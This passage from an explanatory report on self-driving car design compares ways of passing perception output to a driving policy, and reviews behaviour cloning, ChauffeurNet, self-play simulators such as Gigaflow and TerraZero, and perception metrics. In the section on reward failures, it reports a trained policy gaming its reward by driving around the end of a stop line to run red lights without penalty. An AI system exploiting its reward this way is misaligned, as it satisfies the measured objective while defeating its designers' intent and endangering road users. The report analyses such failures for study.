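- the planned route, with pixel values for the car's own speed
- places to stop, such as traffic lights and yield lines

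That comes to about 2.4 million numbers, computed from an object list and a map that would take up far less space. The drawing adds no information and loses some precision, since the 0.4 metres by which the van intrudes into the lane covers less than two pixels. The rule for speed, taken literally, would also give a parked van the value zero, the same as empty road, so the drawing needs another way to mark stationary vehicles.

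Labelling takes as much work as it does for the object list. A person can check the result even faster, since a car drawn on the pavement is easy to spot. The designers' choice of layers determines what the drawing leaves out. The drawing in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has six layers: the route, the drivable area, the lane boundaries, and three for the state of the traffic lights at different times. None of them shows other vehicles, so the van would not appear.

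### Labelled images

In a *semantic segmentation*, the perception module keeps the camera's point of view and replaces the colour of each pixel with a category, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. The van becomes a patch of "vehicle". If the module labels them correctly, the feet become a few pixels of "pedestrian" beneath it, so this format can preserve a clue that the object list loses. But it no longer includes the distance to the van, so the policy has to infer that from the patch's size and position, and it needs several images to infer speed. Brake lights are lost again unless they have their own category.

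Anyone can check a labelled image by laying it over the photograph, but labelling by hand is slow. Behl and colleagues cite an average of 90 minutes per image for Cityscapes, a widely used set of street photographs.

Several recent projects avoid this work by drawing the camera's view from boxes and maps. *RAP* (2025) used simple three-dimensional drawings instead of photorealistic rendering and reported better driving on four benchmarks. *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) draws roads, road users and traffic lights in flat colours, and paints buildings black so that they only block the view. It found that a policy trained on such drawings transferred to camera images better than one trained on object lists. However, a drawing made from boxes can hide things that a camera would see, such as the feet under the van if the van is drawn as a solid box that reaches the ground.

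### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the ground or the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that each contains something solid. Stanley, a self-driving car that raced in the desert in 2005, used one. The van fills a block of cells and the feet may fill one or two more. The grid's main advantage is that it can represent an object without classifying it, so a mattress on the road still fills cells even if the system has no category for mattresses. Laser measurements can also supply most of the training data without anyone labelling objects.

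The grid's lack of object labels is also a weakness, because a person and a bollard can fill the same cells, but only the person might walk into the road. A basic grid also omits speed. It does pass on some uncertainty if engineers keep each cell's probability instead of rounding it to "full" or "empty". Suppose a pedestrian has a 90% chance of being at the kerb and a 10% chance of being in the lane. The grid stores 0.9 in one cell and 0.1 in the other. It would store the same numbers if there were a 90% chance of one person at the kerb and a 10% chance of a different person in the lane, so the policy can't distinguish the two cases from the grid alone.

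### Learned feature vectors

At the far end, the state is a set of numbers whose meanings are learned in training. The van affects many of these numbers, but no single number represents it. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) notes that popular designs pass grids of learned features, laid out as a view from above, between modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes such grids, along with object lists and occupancy grids, among the inputs in current use.

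These features need no hand labelling if the training task supplies its own answers, and the choice of task determines what they keep. In *Decoupling Feature Extraction from Policy Learning*, Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019) compared several training tasks on simple robot problems, using vectors of 200 numbers. An *autoencoder* learns to compress an image and rebuild it, so it tends to keep whatever stands out in the picture. In the street scene, it would keep the van but might lose the feet, because leaving them out would barely affect the rebuilt image. Another network learned to infer the robot's action from the images before and after it. Its features recorded the robot's position but left out the target, which the robot could not move.

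The team's best design assigned different parts of the vector to different training tasks. In a simulated task with a wheeled robot, a policy using this design earned an average reward of 238, compared with 244 for a policy given the true positions, 230 with the autoencoder and 185 with raw pixels. In a second navigation task, the design and raw pixels both scored about 232, and the autoencoder scored 193.

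Raffin and colleagues also measured how strongly the numbers in a vector that nobody can read correlated with the true positions of the robot and its target. In their best design, the correlation was 0.98 for the robot's coordinates and 0.61 and 0.73 for the target's. When they trained the whole vector on all the tasks at once, the target's correlations dropped to about 0.2, a weakness that the reward alone would not have explained. Developers could check a driving system's vector for a pedestrian's position in the same way, but only on recordings where they know the true position.

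### How little labelling a policy needs

Behl and colleagues measured how much detail in a labelled image helps a policy drive. They trained policies to imitate CARLA's autopilot on about ten hours of driving in one town, then tested them in a second town in new weather, with no, regular or dense traffic. The labels came from the simulator, so the team estimated how long human labellers would have taken. Careful outlines would have needed about 300 seconds per category and image, and rough ones 20 seconds.

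| Version | Categories | Labelled images | Estimated hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 14 | 6,400 | 7,500 |
| Fewer categories | 6 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| Fewer images | 6 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Fewest images | 6 | 400 | 200 |
| Boxes around objects | 6 | 1,600 | 50 |

Policies using the cheapest version completed 58% of trips, compared with 50% for the most expensive one. Its six categories were road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light and red light, and it left out eight others, including fences, poles and vegetation. Policies that received all 14 drove more cautiously and ran out of time more often. Behl and colleagues suspect that the extra detail made it harder to learn which features mattered. Cutting the number of images from 6,400 to 1,600 made no clear difference, and cutting it to 400 caused a slight drop in performance.

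Removing one more category, by merging lane markings into "road", cut the success rate from 67% to 29%, even with perfect labels from the simulator. The developers could not have learned this by measuring the perception module's accuracy, which was perfect in both cases.

Averaged over five runs, boxes did slightly better than exact outlines in traffic, perhaps because rectangles are simpler for a policy to interpret. They would be worse near the van, because its rectangle covers the gap under the chassis where the pedestrian's feet are visible. The feet would appear in the state only if the detector recognised a pedestrian from feet alone and the software drew pedestrians on top of vehicles.

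The comparison with driving straight from images is harder to judge. Behl and colleagues trained CILRS, a network of the same general design that takes camera images, five times with different random seeds. It completed 26% of trips on average, and its best run completed twice as many as its worst. The version with boxes averaged 58%, with every run between 55% and 61%. But the best CILRS model released by its developers did much better than the retrained ones. In dense traffic and new weather it completed 31% of trips, against 32% for boxes and 29% for outlines, so the labelled images gave no measurable advantage there. The autopilot that all these policies imitated completed only 45%.

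### Whether explicit vision helps

*Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) tested a wider range of representations. Its agents drove through a city and rode a dirt bike along trails in the game Grand Theft Auto V, and fought opponents in a version of Doom. One agent in each task received only the camera image. Others also received some combination of category labels, distances to surfaces, the motion of each pixel and, in Grand Theft Auto, the surfaces' true colours without lighting. The training and test areas did not overlap.

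When the agents received all the extra inputs directly from the game, the success rate in both driving tasks roughly doubled, and the Doom agent killed over 20% more enemies. Category labels and distances helped more than pixel motion and surface colour. The gains were still significant when a small network estimated the extra inputs from the image, so they did not depend on access to the game's internal data.

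A further comparison showed that the gains came from the labels, which helped the agent drive in places it had never visited. Zhou and colleagues retrained the whole system, including the network that estimated the extra inputs, on driving alone, without labels. Both versions completed nearly every trip on the training roads, but on new roads the version without labels needed about ten times as much driving data to match the one with them.

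Two features of the design limit how far the study's results apply to a parked van. The agents received the image as well as the labels, so the study did not test an interface that replaces the image. In the driving tasks, the network only steered, while a simple controller held the speed at 25 miles per hour in the city. Pixel motion might have mattered more if the agents also had to decide when to brake.

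Sax, Emi and colleagues (2018), in *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies*, replaced the image with the internal features of pretrained networks. They took 20 networks from an earlier project, each trained on photographs of rooms for a single task such as estimating distance or recognising objects, and froze them. They then trained about 800 policies by reinforcement learning, most of them on these features, to find a wooden crate, explore, or reach a given point in scans of real buildings. An expanded version, *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019), used 24 networks, with up to 72 buildings for training and 14 for testing.

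Its most useful baseline was a blind agent, which received the same fixed image at every step. When trained in only four buildings, agents that learned from raw images did well there but worse than the blind agent in new buildings. They scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts successful trips and penalizes detours, compared with 0.65 for agents with pretrained features. With the full training set, agents with pretrained features took 15% of the training time to match the final reward of agents that learned from raw images. They also matched the raw-image agents' performance with 8 training buildings instead of 72.

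No single kind of feature was best for every task. Object-recognition features were best for finding the crate and distance features for exploring, but neither did particularly well at the other task. The feature rankings were essentially uncorrelated across the three tasks. A set of four features, chosen to cover the range without reference to any task, scored 0.749 at reaching a given point, close to the 0.76 of the best single feature. An interface that works well for lane-keeping may therefore work poorly for noticing pedestrians, so passing several kinds of features is a reasonable precaution.

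The 2018 version also reports that the advantage disappeared in Doom when the researchers varied the wall textures during training to resemble the test textures. Agents that learned from raw images then generalised as well as the others. Pretrained features are thus partly a substitute for varied training data, and their advantage should shrink as developers collect more varied data.

### New weather, new cameras

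The distribution of images that a car receives has two parts:

P(o) = Σₛ P(s) × P(o | s)

P(s) is how often each situation occurs, and P(o | s) is how that situation appears to the sensors. Dusk, snow or a new camera mainly changes P(o | s). If the perception module gives the same estimate for the same street in sun and at dusk, then f(o_sun) = f(o_dusk), so π(f(o_sun)) = π(f(o_dusk)). The policy then acts the same in both, even if it never trained at dusk. The perception module has to handle the change instead, and developers can train it on labelled photographs from many places, which are easier to get than recordings of expert driving in all of them.

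Rain is a partial exception because it also changes how the car moves. If the friction between tyres and road falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the braking distance from 10 metres per second rises from about 7 metres to 13. If the interface removes every sign of rain, the policy has no basis for braking earlier, so the state needs a field for grip.

*Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on a physical vehicle. The perception network labelled each pixel "road" or "not road" and learned only from the real photographs in Cityscapes. The policy learned only in CARLA, from 28 hours of driving on streets without traffic. It used the black-and-white road image to choose the directions to two points, 5 and 20 metres ahead, and a simple controller steered towards them.

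In simulation, a network that mapped images directly to steering completed about a quarter as many trips in a new town as in its training town. In new weather, it completed none. The split system did better in both. The team then put the split system on a one-fifth-scale truck, with no further training, and ran 11 short trials on real roads. The truck completed 9, and all 11 when the team had randomly altered the colours and brightness of the training images. The best policy that used colour images completed 3. On three longer routes through a real urban area, the truck missed 4 of 23 turns and got stuck once on a kerb, where it needed rescuing.

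The result comes from a small sample of eleven trials of 10 to 50 metres, and the choice of output contributed to it. In the new simulated town, a network that chose points to drive towards from colour images succeeded about twice as often as one that chose steering angles. A policy that mapped the road image directly to steering performed poorly overall. The road image was enough for following an empty road at 3 metres per second, but it leaves out lane markings, traffic lights and any distinction between a van and a wall.

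A labelled image removes colour and texture, but the camera's position still affects it. Mounting the camera half a metre higher moves the edge of the road in every image. Müller and colleagues found that the policy became specific to one camera unless they varied the camera during training, so they used seven fields of view, three heights and three tilts. A list of objects with positions in metres avoids this problem because the perception module converts from camera coordinates before passing the list to the policy.

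### Replacing the perception module

If a policy depends only on its interface with perception, engineers should be able to replace the perception module without changing the policy. *OIL* (Li, Müller and colleagues, 2018) names this as an advantage of its racing system, in which a perception network passes the next five points along the track to a small control network. The experiments kept one perception network and compared different controllers, so they did not test this advantage. The interface also leaves part of the decision to the perception network, which would have to place the points around a parked van for the car to pass it.

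Two projects from late 2026 did make the replacement. Yin and colleagues trained a policy on flat-coloured drawings of camera views for the equivalent of five million hours of simulated driving. The policy's encoder turns the drawings into a fixed number of learned features, and its driving head turns those features into actions. They then froze the head and replaced the encoder with a new one for real camera images. Their software drew the matching view for each real image, and they trained the new encoder until its features for the image matched the old encoder's features for the drawing and the head chose the same actions from both.

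With only 2.2 hours of camera data, the system beat the best competing camera-based planner, which had trained on 1,800 hours of driving. This was on one track of AlpaSim, a simulator built from recordings of real streets. With 25 hours, the system also beat the camera-based systems it was compared with on HUGSIM, a similar simulator whose images were not used to match the encoders. The same head worked with different camera arrangements. However, the camera images were computer reconstructions of real scenes. The scenes also lacked traffic-light states, so the software drew every light unlit, and the matching could not teach the new encoder to tell red from green.

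Xiong and colleagues did much the same with a policy trained on object lists. They kept the policy's head and the part that reads the car's own speed and goal, and trained new image encoders for the road and the other road users on about 2.1 million images paired with object lists. Training the encoders took 10 hours on eight processors, compared with 96 hours on sixteen for the original policy. The resulting system scored higher on HUGSIM than every published system trained by imitating human drivers. However, the encoders had already been trained on HUGSIM's visual style, since about 300,000 of the training images came from it.

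*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) used pairs of simulated and real images to adapt a policy that had learned from simple renderings. On HUGSIM, the adapted policy beat the original version of the same network at every difficulty level except the most extreme.

All three projects needed paired data because their interfaces consist of learned features. Nobody can write a specification for such features, so a new encoder has to learn to imitate the old one. If the interface were an object list instead, a supplier could build a perception module from a written description of the format, without access to the policy.

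### When the streets themselves are different

A new city also changes P(s), the mix of situations, and hiding appearance from the policy doesn't prevent this. Lanes may be narrower, vans may park on both sides, and cyclists may ride closer to the car. The perception module can detect all of this correctly and the policy may still respond badly, because it wasn't trained in those conditions.

In *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors*, agents trained to reach points less than 5 metres away scored 0.84 with one of the best pretrained features, but their score fell to 0.56 when the goal was more than 5 metres away. The score of agents that learned from raw images fell further, from 0.70 to 0.33, but good features did not prevent the loss. Longer trips are harder for any agent, so the change in distance between training and testing accounts for only part of the drop.

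Behl and colleagues' tests suggest the same thing. Even with perfect labels, the six-category policy failed on a third of its trips in the new town. The autopilot it imitated failed on about 22%, averaged over the same three levels of traffic. Neither perception nor the difficulty of the task explains the difference of roughly 11 percentage points.

The usual remedy is to train the policy on a wider range of situations. In Yin and colleagues' simulator, each vehicle starts with randomly chosen handling, speed limit and driving style. The team still found differences between simulated and human traffic, and added recorded scenes towards the end of training. *Pictura* (2026) reports that a policy trained on drawn views could drive on road layouts from real recordings without further training, though its views of those layouts were also drawn.

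Developers who use a readable interface can check for this problem before the policy drives. They can run the perception module while a human drives in the new city, log the lane widths, gaps and speeds it outputs, and compare them with the policy's training data. If a tenth of the gaps beside parked vans are narrower than any in training, the policy needs more training on narrow gaps, even if the perception module is accurate.

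## Training the policy in a simplified world

A policy that receives only the state can learn to drive without camera images. Training requires either recordings of the state while a good driver was driving, or a simulator that moves boxes around a map. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed of photorealistic simulators as tens of frames per second. The paper's own simulator, which tracks only positions, speeds and road geometry, computes 1.3 million steps per second on one server-grade graphics processor, counting one step for each simulated road user.

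Recordings are also easier to alter when they contain coordinates instead of images. An engineer can show the policy a parked van from half a metre further left by changing a few coordinates. A camera recording would need a new image, with a different part of the street visible behind the van.

### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning suffers from covariate shift, in which small mistakes carry the car into positions missing from the recordings. If the trained policy points the car one degree off course at 10 metres per second, the car drifts 17 centimetres sideways every second. After three seconds it is half a metre from where the expert would be.

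A rough calculation shows how fast this adds up. Let the policy make a mistake in a fraction ε of steps when the situation is familiar, and let a trip have T steps. If the policy recovers from each mistake at once, the trip contains εT bad steps on average. If each mistake instead leads to unfamiliar situations in which every later step is bad too, the average is about

εT² / 2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 5 bad steps instead of 0.1. Doubling the length of the trip raises the 0.1 to 0.2 and the 5 to 20. More recordings of good driving reduce ε, but they don't teach the policy to recover from mistakes.

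### ChauffeurNet

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, tested how far a very large set of recordings could go. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, used about 30 million examples of expert driving, or some 60 days at the wheel without a break. Waymo's existing perception software turned the camera and laser data into a state, which the team drew as a set of images from above. Each image covered a square 80 metres across, at 20 centimetres per pixel. The policy received seven inputs:

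- the road map, including lanes, kerbs, crossings and stop signs
- the traffic lights over the past second
- the speed limits
- the planned route
- the outline of the car itself
- boxes for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians over the past second
- the car's own positions over the past eight seconds

It used these to produce ten points for the car to pass through over the next two seconds, and a separate controller calculated the steering and acceleration.

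Including the car's past positions in the network's input caused a problem. In the recordings, an expert approaching a stop sign has already begun to slow down, so a network can fit the data by learning to brake whenever the car is already braking. When that network drives, nothing starts the braking, and the car never stops at the sign. Bansal and colleagues removed the past positions from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other information, such as the sign itself.

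Even with this fix, plain imitation failed in some situations. The policy followed lanes and stopped for signs and red lights in simulation. But in 20 approaches to a car parked at the side of a two-way street, it hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In another 20 runs, the team started it off-centre and at an angle on a curve, and it never recovered.

The team's first remedy was to add mistakes to the data. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the new midpoint to the original end, so the example showed a car returning to its lane. These altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, to keep the policy from learning to swerve. Some altered paths hit other vehicles or climbed the kerb, and the team deliberately kept them.

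The second remedy was to penalise bad outcomes directly. For each future moment, the network also predicted B(x, y), the probability that the car would cover the pixel at (x, y). The collision loss is the average over all pixels of

B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

where Obj is 1 if another road user occupies the pixel and 0 otherwise. A similar loss penalised leaving the road, and another penalised departing from the shape of the target path at any speed. The recordings contained no collisions, so the collision loss would have had little effect once the policy imitated the expert well. The altered paths supplied the missing collisions.

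The two remedies conflict when an altered path runs through a parked car, because copying the path reduces the imitation loss but increases the collision loss. The team tried halving the weight of the imitation loss for every example and, separately, switching it off for a random half of them.

| Version | Parked car | Off-centre start on a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | hit it in about half of runs | never recovered |
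| With altered paths | hit it in about half | recovered in half |
| With altered paths and added losses | hit it in about half | recovered in half |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | hit it in about half | always recovered |
| The same, with imitation off for half the examples | hit it in 10% | always recovered |

Training on altered paths taught the policy to recover, but it still didn't get past the parked car. Adding losses didn't fix this until the team also switched off imitation for some examples. The 10% in the last row is two collisions in 20 runs, and in some runs the car approached too fast to have room to steer around the parked car. Behind a slow car, the last version did worse than the half-weight version, and twice tried to overtake and grazed the left edge of the road.

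In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, the version trained by plain imitation predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version, even though the final version drove far better.

Waymo then used the final version in place of its usual planner in a minivan on a private test track. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* reports that the minivan followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. Bansal and colleagues judged the new planner not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning, and expected rare and highly interactive situations to need reinforcement learning. Waymo had put off reinforcement learning because it requires an accurate model of how other road users behave.

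### Gigaflow

*Self-play* avoids the need for such a model by having copies of one policy control all the road users. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, applied self-play to driving in a simulator called Gigaflow, without using any recordings of human drivers.

Gigaflow places up to 150 road users on stretched, skewed and mirrored copies of eight maps from the CARLA simulator. Each has to reach a random destination, usually by way of a few waypoints. One network controls them all, from pedestrians to trucks, and they differ only in size, handling and driving style. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 combinations of changes to forward and sideways acceleration. Its inputs are lists of numbers:

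- the road user's own speed, size, steering angle and position in the lane
- up to 80 points along the surrounding lanes, each with its driving distance to the next goal
- up to 80 points along the nearest road edges
- nearby stop lines and traffic lights
- the position, direction, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres

A real perception module would not deliver all of this perfectly, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made the simulated information less complete and the traffic less reliable. The policy never receives other drivers' destinations, accelerations or driving styles. Training deletes 40% of the road-edge points and half of the lane points at random, and adds noise to the vehicle's own state and movement. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and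 some are missing. However, Gigaflow does not remove objects that are blocked from view, so a pedestrian behind a parked van still appears in the inputs as long as she is among the 20 nearest road users.

The reward also varies. Each driver gains a point for reaching a waypoint or destination and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red, harsh acceleration and several other things. The weights of most of these terms are drawn at random for each driver at the start of an episode. The collision penalty, for example, is

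α + 0.1 × speed in metres per second

with α anywhere from 0 to 3. A driver with α = 3 that hits something at 10 metres per second loses 4 points. A driver with α = 0 loses 1 point, exactly what it gains by reaching a waypoint, so it has little reason to be careful. The network receives the weights of the driver it is controlling but not those of anyone else. It therefore learns a whole range of driving styles and has to cope with strangers who may be reckless. After training, engineers select a cautious driver by setting the weights.

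The network has six million parameters, half of which are used to estimate future reward and are needed only for training. A full run covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the paper's figure of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

Most of those kilometres are uneventful, so the software discards about 80% of the steps and keeps those where the action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected. This more than doubled the training speed. Some manoeuvres still took a long distance to learn. In a test where a blockage forced several motorway lanes to merge into one, cars in the far lane merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training. Merging three streams of traffic without traffic lights took the full 1.6 billion.

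### Results outside its own simulator

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. The CARLA benchmark consists of long routes with staged hazards. nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded scenes of real traffic and then let simulated vehicles react.

| Benchmark (score out of 100) | Gigaflow | Best earlier result in the comparison |
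|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, val14 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The Waymax score is the team's own combination of progress, collisions and leaving the road. In CARLA, Gigaflow and its strongest rival both received the exact positions of all road users. The states in nuPlan and Waymax came from real sensor data, with errors such as missing traffic-light colours and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. The policy tolerated these errors better than one might expect, given the simple noise in its training.

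The team also examined every collision in the two benchmarks based on recordings. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The team judged nine unavoidable because the scene began in an invalid position or a road user appeared inside the car's outline. In four others, a pedestrian following a recorded path walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and in the last two, other drivers ran red lights. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team blamed 55.6% on the benchmark's simulated traffic, for example when a vehicle swerved into the car, and 41.7% on scenes that began with a collision already under way. They judged the other five collisions, or 2.7%, avoidable and the policy's fault.

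The developers made these judgements about their own system, although they published videos of the incidents. If they are right, a perfect driver would have scored only slightly higher on the benchmarks, so a high score shows little about how the policy would handle harder traffic.

The paper's most quoted figure, an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes entirely from Gigaflow's own simulator rather than an outside benchmark. For this test, the team removed the noise from the vehicles' movement, restored CARLA's normal traffic lights and let the policy act about 15 times a second. Copies of the same policy drove all 50 vehicles, each with the heaviest collision penalty used in training. For reference, the paper cites an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The two figures don't show that the policy is safer than a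 person, because human drivers share the road with drunk, distracted and impatient people and have to perceive other road users for themselves.

### Failures that come from the reward

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt at the University of Tartu in Estonia to build a similar system for a real car in that city. The group trained two policies on a detailed map of Tartu with PufferDrive, a freely available simulator. The policies scored between 17 and 30 on CARLA's three sets of routes, where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. On Waymax, the better of the two collided in 2.2% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

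The Tartu networks had about a tenth as many parameters, and the stronger one trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, so scale may explain some of the gap. But Sisask and colleagues watched the failures one by one and traced many to the reward.

In the Tartu group's simulator, a car lost points for crossing a stop line on red, and each line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through on red without a penalty. This caused about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the group reviewed. Most of the rest came from a difference in definitions. CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction, even if the car crossed the line earlier. Gigaflow almost never ran red lights in CARLA, although its reward for them was very similar, as far as the group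 could tell. Nobody has explained why only one of the two policies used the loophole.

The reward had no term for stop signs because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from the far more common yield signs, and the group didn't want the car to stop at every yield sign. They were also unsure how Gigaflow had handled stop signs, since the main text of that paper mentions a penalty at stop signs but its list of reward terms covers only red lights. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

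The same gap appears with pedestrians. The Tartu reward has no term specific to them, and the policy stopped for a person waiting at a crossing in 39% of 64 tests. When the person was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15% of tests and usually passed behind them in the rest. The interface may be part of the cause. The group's real perception software doesn't classify objects, so they left object categories out of the policy's inputs. The policy has to recognise pedestrians from their size and speed, which leaves only size when a pedestrian is standing still at the kerb.

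A subtler problem is that the policy can learn to run long red lights, because reinforcement learning normally *discounts* later rewards. A point earned t steps from now is worth γᵗ points today. Gigaflow uses γ = 0.999, so waiting ten seconds at a light, or about 33 steps, reduces the value of everything afterwards by 3%, and waiting a minute reduces it by 18%. If the wait is long enough, running the light and accepting the penalty gives a higher discounted reward than waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by keeping every red light in training to ten seconds or less. The resulting policy also waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

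### Adding a little human driving

Engineers can keep adding reward terms, but they have to think of each one first. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simple reward of plus one for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road. It then adds a small amount of human driving data to discourage strange behaviour.

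They first trained an imitator, τ, by behaviour cloning on as little as ten minutes of recordings. They then trained the driving policy, π, by self-play to minimise

self-play loss + λ × D(τ, π)

where D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and λ sets how much that difference matters. Training measures D in the situations that π itself gets into. The imitator would drive badly alone, for the reasons ChauffeurNet's first version did, but here self-play provides the practice at recovering from mistakes.

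Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes, with all other road users following their recorded paths. The table shows the share of scenes in which the policy was at fault for a collision, alongside results for SMART, a leading imitation method.

| Human driving used | Imitation only (SMART) | Self-play with human data |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
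| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

Half an hour of human data gave most of the benefit, and the differences below that row are within the margin of error. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23% without human data to 2% with it. Much of the improvement seems to come from driving more slowly, since the average trip took 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8.

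With half an hour of human data, the policy also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. In the 200 hardest scenes, the rate of at-fault collisions was still 2.1% to 2.8%. The other road users were recordings and could not react to a car that cut in, so the tests may exaggerate the harm an aggressive driver would do.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier replaced the small imitator with a large model of human driving. Its simulated vehicles followed recorded human paths much more closely, with an average error of 4.1 metres instead of 12.7. The collision rate barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.6% in the figures that Wu and colleagues cite. Driving like a person and avoiding collisions are partly separate goals, so a policy can improve at one without improving at the other.

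### Failures that come from the simulated world

Other failures come from features of the real street that the simulator leaves out, and even a perfect reward would not fix them. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the group varied how strongly simulated cars responded to steering and acceleration. Before that, the policies had learned the exact handling of one simulated car and steered too much or too little in any other. They also hit light poles. CARLA represents a pole as a box that extends over the lane, so the group left poles out of the policy's inputs.

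The simulated traffic can be unrealistic. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car coming out of a side road with a stop line, and had the policy drive both. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one case. The cars were coordinating by reacting to each other, which works among copies of one policy but could fail with a human driver who expects to have priority. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake when another car was coming, and both cars then braked and stayed stopped. This is partly because the reward has no term for priority, but the policy had also trained almost entirely with drivers that behaved as it did.

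The group's training records show how much a driver's safety depends on other drivers. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions, though only about 19% of random pairs of cars would include one. The other driver's weight made little difference. Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres were driven in a simulation without such drivers.

Wu and colleagues, at the simulation company Applied Intuition, criticise Gigaflow for using artificial maps, for moving all road users according to one set of equations, and for leaving out roadworks, crashed vehicles and people who cross the road away from crossings. Their system, TerraZero, takes its maps from real cities and adds all of these, along with vehicles that follow hand-written rules instead of the learned policy. Like Gigaflow, it uses no human driving in training.

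TerraZero's policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan's val14 scenes, just ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8. Its result on InterPlan is more informative. InterPlan modifies nuPlan scenes to include roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and stopped vehicles that the car has to steer around. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that scores 92 on val14, scores only 42 on InterPlan. TerraZero's policy scored 70.87, and the best earlier system scored 63.66. Gigaflow has no InterPlan score. On a larger set of the same kinds of scene, TerraZero's policy caused few collisions but scored only 67 for progress along its route, so its main weakness was failing to get past the obstacle.

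InterPlan's hazards are largely the ones that Wu and colleagues had added to the training. The result is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn to handle hazards simulated in training, but weaker evidence that it can handle hazards that were left out.

Their own tests also suggest that the artificial maps matter less than the missing road users. They trained separate policies on different sets of maps and compared them in several cities. A policy trained on five artificial CARLA towns came within 0.018 of the best average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Singapore, where people drive on the left, a policy trained only on American streets scored as well for realism as one whose training had included Singapore. Each comparison used only about 100 scenes, but the differences were small throughout.

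All of these self-play systems simplify training by giving the policy its state directly from the simulator. None of them has driven a real vehicle, and connecting them to cameras is a separate problem. Sisask and colleagues expect that their policy will need training with hidden objects and detection errors before it can drive in Tartu. TerraZero has a setting, off by default, that slightly shifts positions and drops some road users from the inputs.

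## Scoring perception by its effect on decisions

A real car's perception module, unlike a simulator, will miss some objects, misplace others and report some that don't exist. Engineers need to know which errors will change how the car drives. The standard scores give most errors similar weight, so several groups have tried to score perception by its effect on a policy's decisions.

### Matching boxes to labels

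The standard test compares the module's boxes with labelled boxes on recorded sensor data. A program pairs a detected box with a labelled one if they are close enough. The usual KITTI rule for cars divides the overlap of the two boxes by the total space they cover, and requires at least 70%. nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, uses the distance between the boxes' centres, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages the four results. A labelled object without a partner is a miss, and a detection without a partner is a false positive, or phantom. Two fractions summarise the result:

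precision = matched detections / all detections

recall = matched detections / all labelled objects

Each detection has a confidence score, and engineers set the threshold that score must reach for the detection to count. Suppose a scene has 20 cars. A strict threshold might give 12 correct detections and no false ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. A loose threshold might give 19 correct detections and 6 false ones, for a precision of 76% and a recall of 95%. *Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over object classes. Benchmarks differ in how they calculate it, and Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, cite surveys that found more than ten variants.

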